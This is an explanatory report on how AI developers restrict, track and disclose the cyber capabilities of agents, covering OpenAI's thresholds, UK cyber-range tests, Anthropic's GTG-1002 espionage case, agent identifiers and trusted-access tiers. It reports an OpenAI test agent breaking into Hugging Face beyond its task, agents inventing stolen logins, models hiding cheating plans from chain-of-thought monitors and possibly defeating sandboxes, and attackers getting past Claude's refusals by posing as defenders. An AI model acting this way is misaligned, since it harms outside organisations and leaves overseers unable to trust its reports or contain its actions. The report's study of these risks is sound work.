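# How AI developers restrict, track and disclose the cyber capabilities of their agents

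## How offensive cyber capability in AI agents is measured and managed

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find security flaws in computer systems and exploit them to gain access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, often before their release, has measured this ability since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Companies that build such models have to decide who may use this ability, how to monitor what a model does with it, and whom to tell when something goes wrong.

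### Agents and dual use

A language model only produces text. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code runner, a browser or an account. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, instructions and permissions and carries out the actions. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a web server is slow. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the server and returns the result, the model writes the next command, and so on until the task ends or the budget runs out. The damage an agent could do depends heavily on what its harness can access. Siddik (2026) therefore argues in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the research, that filtering a model's output does not contain an agent that can already run code on a machine.

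Most security skills are dual use, meaning they are useful to both defenders and attackers. For example, an engineer might send an agent the request "here is the code of a login page; find a way past it and write a script that proves it works" to learn whether their company's page needs an urgent repair. An attacker who has obtained the code might send the same request, and a filter cannot distinguish the two from the text alone.

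Blocking cyber requests from attackers and defenders alike hinders legitimate security work. Siddik recounts that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial safety filters blocked the analysis of real attack commands because they could not distinguish incident response from misuse. Blocking a legitimate request in this way is called a false positive. Defenders have a lot to gain from capable models. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week sprint in which AISI's own engineers used them to look for weak settings in the institute's cloud systems.

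### Misuse, overreach and where the agent runs

A person can misuse an agent, for instance by directing it to steal a hospital's records. An agent can also exceed its task on its own, for instance when its operator sets it an exercise on one machine and it breaks into another that holds the answer. Checking customers' identities helps against misuse but doesn't stop an agent from overstepping while it works for an honest engineer.

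OpenAI treats the two risks separately in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which it decides whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The company can argue that it has guarded against malicious users because the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (prompts that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent), because monitoring will stop abusers in time, or because everyone with access is trustworthy. For the risk from what it calls a misaligned model, it can point to evidence that the model follows instructions, to oversight of the model's actions, or to a system design that leaves the model no way to cause harm. It can also argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks by itself, but that argument weakens as models approach OpenAI's top cyber level, which it defines in terms of a model that works without human intervention.

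Cyber skill can also make a model's other dangerous abilities harder to manage. Sandboxes and monitoring services are software, so a model good at defeating software may be able to defeat them. OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that a model that could bypass these controls and act on its own over long periods might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

Where the agent runs also matters. In public deployment, customers use it through a product, and the developer knows little about most of them. In internal use, the developer's own staff give it practical work. In training and testing, the developer runs it on exercises to improve or measure it, sometimes with protections removed on purpose. A reduced-safeguard evaluation is a run with refusals, classifiers or monitors switched off to measure a model's full ability. These runs are useful because a model that declined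 every hacking exercise would score zero and look harmless, whatever it could do after a successful jailbreak. But they are also dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an internal test with reduced cyber refusals, as OpenAI disclosed that month.

In its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its mix of protections depends on the setting. During training, the company relies on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully depend on alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and inference runs with tools.

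### Restriction, tracking and disclosure

Restrictions limit what an agent can do, or for whom. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also add safety classifiers, which are separate detectors that check requests, outputs or a model's internal activity and flag or block what looks harmful. Instead of refusing a flagged request, a developer can use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Trusted access gives verified users more cyber capability, or fewer blocks, than the general public gets. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

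Developers track what their agents are doing, ideally in real time. Logs record commands and network traffic. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads a model's written reasoning, usually together with its actions, to detect misconduct. How well this works depends on how much the reasoning reveals about what the model is doing. OpenAI gives the example of a model that plans to cheat, which is harder to catch if it leaves the plan out of its reasoning. Human reviewers handle alerts from automated systems and can stop a run or close an account.

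Disclosure is what the developer tells people outside the company. Developers disclose some information when they release a model. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying a major model, though it reserves the right to redact for safety or to protect intellectual property. After an incident, disclosure means telling the affected organisations, the authorities and the public.

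A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it, without being told to by its operator or an attacker. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, engineers might discover that a test environment they thought was sealed had an open internet connection all along. If a thief directs an agent to steal data and it does, the theft causes serious harm but is not a control incident, because the agent did what its user asked.

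### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the one called High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

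A model with tools is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and execute new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before outside release, protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and tighter security around the model. At the Critical level, requirements also apply during development, and the company must halt further work until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars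 in damage, which is far above the scale of much ordinary computer crime.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results together with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore assesses its own models, although it may bring in outside testers. It may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

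When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 18 August it still described the framework's revision as future work. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

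These levels are specific to OpenAI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, lists features that recur across developers' policies, such as conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full ability in tests. METR also stresses that each policy has its own approach to managing risk. A "High" rating from OpenAI therefore does not show how another company would classify the same model.

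### What the UK's simulated attacks show

The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's score on one such exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

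These exercises test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion uses many of them in sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to get through. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. A third, "Zero Energy", has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in.

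| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
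| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With ten attempts per model, small differences mean little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 had scored 2 of 10 when AISI first reported on it, and the extra successful run in the later count is too small a change to be meaningful. On Zero Energy, however, an older model failed every attempt and two newer ones succeeded every time, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

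AISI has also tried to estimate how fast models are improving, using the length of task, in expert working time, that they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is less certain than the direction. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. The results also understate what the models can do because AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with as many as 100 million on the two earlier ranges.

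The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that OpenAI models breached it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both costs are small for an attacker. The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.

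Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The network was small and had no real users. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

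Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a limit that the range did not. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on tasks that test evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's finding and the range result are compatible if the testers define "hardened" differently, and they probably do. That is a problem for OpenAI's thresholds, both of which use the word.

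Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

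Haigh also estimated how long access controls might remain effective. He expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or monitoring, to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. By AISI's figures, these models trail the leaders by four to six months, down from six to ten months in 2025. But AISI warned in July 2026 that the narrower gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

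## Tracking deployed agents: the espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they labelled GTG-1002, was using the agent to break into other organisations and steal data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, is the main account of the case. The company believes this was the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI system.

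The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them. The attackers were outside customers using a released product, so Anthropic had to recognise the campaign from how they used the model.

### The agent's share of the work

The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each intrusion into small jobs for several copies of Claude Code. The agent surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen logins and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A person reviewed the agent's findings before it moved to a live attack, used stolen logins on especially sensitive systems or removed data. In a shorter announcement of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical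 decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, the agent worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not explain in the report how it counted. The figure measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much it decided. Only Anthropic has the logs needed to check such claims. The day after publication, it corrected one of them, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

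The agent was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to verify its findings. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### From detection to disclosure

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude lacked the context that would have shown otherwise. Monitoring detected the campaign only later, because of the sustained activity. Anthropic's report does not give the date of the first intrusion, so it is unclear from the report how long the agent operated unnoticed.

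The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and coordinated with the authorities. It banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the attackers' accounts may have stayed active for part of that time. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", so it is unclear whether all of the roughly 30 targets were told. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. In response to the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

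### What a developer can see

Claude Code runs commands on the customer's machine, but the model that chooses them normally runs on remote servers, so Claude Code has to send it the results. A developer that hosts the model can therefore read the prompts, the tool calls and much of what those calls return. In the espionage campaign, Claude received far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic took this as evidence that the agent was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

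Account details can connect requests that look harmless separately. In a case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) found that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the clues included users' prompts in Simplified Chinese, their use of VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and their requests for posts in the voices of ordinary Americans. Investigators can look back only as far as the developer's records go, and Anthropic later made data retention a condition of access to its most capable models.

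Deciding which behaviour should raise an alarm is harder. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A detector that counted techniques would have missed the framework that set the group apart, which let the agent link many stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic is developing signals for that kind of behaviour, such as long runs of autonomous steps and an agent's own decisions to change direction during an intrusion.

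The same data show that GTG-1002 was unusual. Although 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, most people used the model to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. But the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of that increase may come from better detection. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

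### What a developer cannot see

A developer loses sight of an operation when the attacker switches to another company's model or to one that runs on the attacker's own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned what followed only because the user later returned to have status reports edited, and these suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described the use of locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

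The developer also cannot directly observe what happens to the victim. OpenAI cautions that its evidence about one scam network came mainly from the scammers' own messages, and that it could not verify how many people they had defrauded. An agent may also invent results. If Claude reports a stolen password in a transcript, an investigator still has to confirm, with the victim or by some other means, that the password works. It therefore matters that Anthropic counted only the intrusions it had validated.

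### Criticism of the missing indicators

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. The Stack quoted a security consultant, "Kostas T", who complained that the company had promoted its model's abilities without giving defenders a single indicator. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont made much the same complaint, adding that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that outsiders could do little to validate the report.

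Anthropic agrees with Beaumont about the tools. It wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and put its own effort into connecting that software to the agent. The two sides disagree about whether this connection is a significant advance. Anthropic argues that it is, citing the campaign's speed and the small amount of human labour involved, but outsiders cannot verify either.

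Digitpatrox reports that the news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer. Anthropic had said in its report that it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some defenders may have received indicators privately. Private sharing would not have helped targets Anthropic did not know about. Publishing the indicators would have let any company search its old logs for the attackers' servers.

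Anthropic later came closer to what the critics wanted. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists indicators for several groups and names the malware that one of them used.

### Later cases in the 2026 threat reports

Anthropic released that report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by public software that supplies much of the same framework.

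| Anthropic's label | Who was behind it | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Roughly 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider taken in a single breach |
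| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in around four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

The last entry contrasts most strikingly with GTG-1002, a well-funded state group, because a single person ran the campaign. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. It also distinguishes how autonomously the AI acts from how much harm an attack does. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step.

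GTG-20006 also complicates the argument about indicators. When a security product recognised the group's malware, the group's agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Published file fingerprints soon stop working against an attacker who does this, although server addresses can still help past victims discover that they were hit.

The theft of API keys, the secret codes that link a program's requests to a paying customer's account, is the most serious development for account-level tracking. An attacker with a stolen key uses computing power at the owner's expense, and the activity appears in the developer's logs as the owner's. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of their owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the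 keys in both cases came from its customers' systems, not its own. Banning an account does little to stop such an attacker, because the account belongs to a victim and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access a stronger, unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. This is encouraging, but some activity may have gone undetected.

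OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, covert influence operations and an apparent attempt to gather information on people in the United States. Its June report describes two Chinese influence campaigns that drew little or no public engagement, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) covers a similar case from August. None of these cases involves an agent breaking into a network. Much of the public detail about intrusions by customers' agents therefore comes from Anthropic, and it may reflect what the company looks for and publishes as much as what attackers prefer.

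*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an outside report by OALABS Research, describes an intruder who took over a server and used it to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's working files before cleaning the machine. Those files showed that the intruder had run most of the attacks through Claude Code and had made less use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each developer could have seen only the requests sent to its own model.

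### The victim's side

The owner of that server had the evidence because the attacker left it there. Most victims have only their own logs, which typically record a network address, a time and a request. If an agent uses the same tools as a human intruder, these entries do not show which model or account was used, or who gave the instructions. Requests made at high speed may suggest automation, but they could also come from an ordinary script.

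After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could tell what kind of system had attacked it but not whose it was. It recognised the attack as the work of an autonomous agent system and suggested that the attacker had built the system on a harness for security research, according to ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*. Hugging Face published this on 16 July without naming an owner. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, which it had established through its own investigation, Scientific American reports. The link was in OpenAI's records, which Hugging Face had no means of searching.

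Guru and colleagues found that MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue for describing attacks, has no codes for an agent that runs a whole attack or changes course on its own. A victim can record the individual techniques in standard form, but not that an agent was combining them. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

### Proposals for identifying agents

Alan Chan and co-authors described ways to close this gap before any of these incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where agents operate, what they do and who uses them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) develops the idea of identifiers. Each would belong to one running instance, such as a single chat session, much as an aircraft's registration distinguishes it from other planes of the same model. People who encounter the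 instance could look up information about it, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) extends this to shared systems outside the agent. These systems would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact with others, and detect and remedy harmful actions. They depend on many organisations adopting the same protocols, because a website can't use an identifier it can't read.

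Governments have since taken up part of the idea. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, according to CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first from these countries to address the security of agents specifically. The agencies recommend that organisations using agents give each one a verified identity and credentials that expire soon after they are issued. They also list reduced accountability among the risks of agents, according to A&O Shearman, and advise organisations to begin with lower-risk tasks.

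### One action, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reorder supplies. The hospital registers the agent with an identity service, which records the hospital as the responsible party and gives the agent a cryptographic key. When an employee asks for more gloves, the service issues a credential, valid for 15 minutes, that lets the agent read one supplier's price list and place one order. The agent signs its request with the key and attaches a session identifier. The supplier's server checks the signature, expiry time and permission, then accepts the order and records the identifier. The hospital logs the same identifier with the employee's instruction and the agent's commands.

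If the agent also tries to download the supplier's customer list, the server refuses because the credential does not cover it. The supplier reports the identifier to the hospital, which cancels the credential and finds the session in its log. The hospital can then see whether the employee asked for the list or the agent tried to download it unprompted. Without the scheme, the supplier would have only a network address and a failed request, and might never find out whom to ask.

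Agent identifiers would have done little against GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues report that the group ran Claude Code on its own machine, which it had set up for security testing. Commands then travel from the attacker's machine to the target without passing through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic cannot attach an identifier, and the attacker has good reason not to. Websites could refuse all agents without one, but they would first have to distinguish an unidentified agent from a person or an ordinary script. Identifiers are more promising for agents whose operators have no reason to conceal them, including a developer's own test agents, which OpenAI began to monitor more closely after the Hugging Face breach. Even then, the operator's network would have to add the identifier, because an agent that has exceeded its limits may not attach it.

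### Spoofing, privacy and present use

A false or stolen identifier could be worse than none if it leads investigators to an innocent party. The stolen API keys in Anthropic's report already have this effect. Short-lived credentials would reduce the damage, since a key that expires within the hour cannot support a month of attacks, but they would not eliminate it. Anthropic also describes malware that stays on a victim's device and sends the attacker each new login session, which lets the attacker replace an expired credential with a fresh one.

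Privacy is the other main objection. An identifier that follows an agent from site to site could reveal what its user reads, buys or asks about, and activity logs may contain medical details or trade secrets that would be worth stealing. Chan and co-authors acknowledge the privacy risk and warn that these measures could concentrate power in the companies that hold the information. Operators could partly reduce the privacy risk by giving websites only a meaningless number and connecting it to a user only to investigate an incident. The victim would then depend on the operator's cooperation, as Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's.

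Some pieces are already in use. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT agent, which browses the web on a user's behalf, signs its requests so that websites can verify their origin. The signature identifies the product but not the user or the task, so it covers only the first part of the hospital example. The six-agency guidance does not oblige anyone to adopt the rest. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) places it alongside an initiative on agent standards at NIST, the US standards institute, and tells companies to expect stricter compliance requirements. The agencies treat the standards as immature. In a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, they tell organisations to assume for now that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo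 an agent's actions over efficiency.

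## OpenAI's access tiers, from Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Astra

The operators of GTG-1002 got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms. OpenAI tries to check such claims in advance through verification tiers, which Anthropic also has. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, users prove who they are and the company then relaxes some of its safeguards for them. The programme began with an identity check and an invitation-only option. By November it involved three approvals, and OpenAI reserved its most capable cyber model for customers with the approval that was hardest to get.

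### February to June: verified users and permissive models

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long hindered honest security work. Individuals could verify their identity on a ChatGPT web page, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to cover a whole team. Researchers who needed a model that refused less could apply for an invitation. The programme still prohibited data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing of systems.

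In April the company added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to do more security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the wider programme would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers would get the new model at first. Verified customers who wanted the model had to provide further evidence that they were defenders. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said government applicants went through the same vetting as businesses. OpenAI also gave the model to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

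GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a preview for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive. It did not intend the model to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. A June update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

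OpenAI tightened account security at the same time. From 1 June, individuals who used its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system had equivalent protection. These rules are meant to stop a thief from taking over a verified account and using its privileges, which an identity check alone does not prevent.

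### The government's limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the US government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had a larger role and were approving each customer's access. It called GPT-5.6 Sol the first frontier model that an American company had launched under a government-managed access list, and said this went further than the voluntary reviews in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

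According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI complied because it saw the process as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but it objected to making such a process the "long-term default". The wide release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI had given Sol a High rating, the same as GPT-5.4, but had not restricted GPT-5.4 to such a list. The limit on Sol therefore did not follow from OpenAI's own threshold. The delay was short, at thirteen days, but during the preview defenders who had passed OpenAI's identity check were not guaranteed access.

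### August: Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two tiers within Daybreak, its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with relaxed safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The tiers differ much more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

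| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cyber requests to Sol. Removing them made almost no difference on the tested requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. The test covers only the riskiest work, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary tasks such as investigating a break-in.

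GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some exploit tests but worse on one that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them. OpenAI attributed the worse result to the model's sometimes shorter reports. In August, Red access therefore offered customers broader permission more than greater capability.

Individuals faced stricter account rules under Daybreak. OpenAI announced that they would all need a physical security key from 1 September, and its support page later gave existing users until 1 October. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. Individual applicants must also be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Organisations apply through a separate process, and OpenAI may ask about their security work and intended uses.

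### What happens to one request

When an unverified user makes a request, the model may decline it because of its safety training, or classifiers may block it, slow it down or reroute it to a fallback model. Since GPT-5.6, some of these classifiers have read the model's internal activity as well as its text. In ChatGPT, the user may see a notice that a fallback model has taken over, while a program using OpenAI's API may receive an error. OpenAI also looks for abuse afterward and can act against the account.

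Verified users get more permissive access to the same model only if they work in the approved workspace or project, an administrator has enabled Daybreak there, and they switch it on for the request. In Codex, the switch is off by default, so an approved engineer who forgets to turn it on gets the standard refusals. The default also keeps full safeguards in place for routine programming, even in an approved account.

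The classifiers allow more when Daybreak is on. Blue keeps the model's trained refusals, while Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Neither tier removes every block, and OpenAI warns on its support page that even approved customers may have a request refused or rerouted if it looks high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous.

### A compiled program, tier by tier

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled version, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Defenders use it to study malware, and attackers use it to look for flaws in commercial software.

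In April OpenAI presented reverse engineering as one of the main additions in GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the analyst would have needed the highest tier. About three weeks later, OpenAI listed it among the tasks open to anyone with trusted access to GPT-5.5. Daybreak places malware analysis, which is closely related, in Blue. On a standard account, she might get an answer or set off a classifier, depending on how the request looks.

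Someone who finds a flaw in a program may want a working exploit to prove that it is serious. In May, OpenAI published a comparison of how its models handled such a request, using a flaw that was already public. The standard GPT-5.5 refused or flagged the request, while the trusted-access version wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When the next prompt asked for an attack on a live web address, the trusted-access version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local copy.

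The prompt for the live attack contained no evidence that the user owned the address. At the highest tier, OpenAI relies largely on its earlier judgment of the customer, backed by monitoring and the customer's promise to test only authorised systems.

By late November 2026 the analyst's options also depended on which model she chose, according to OpenAI's help page:

| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
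|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
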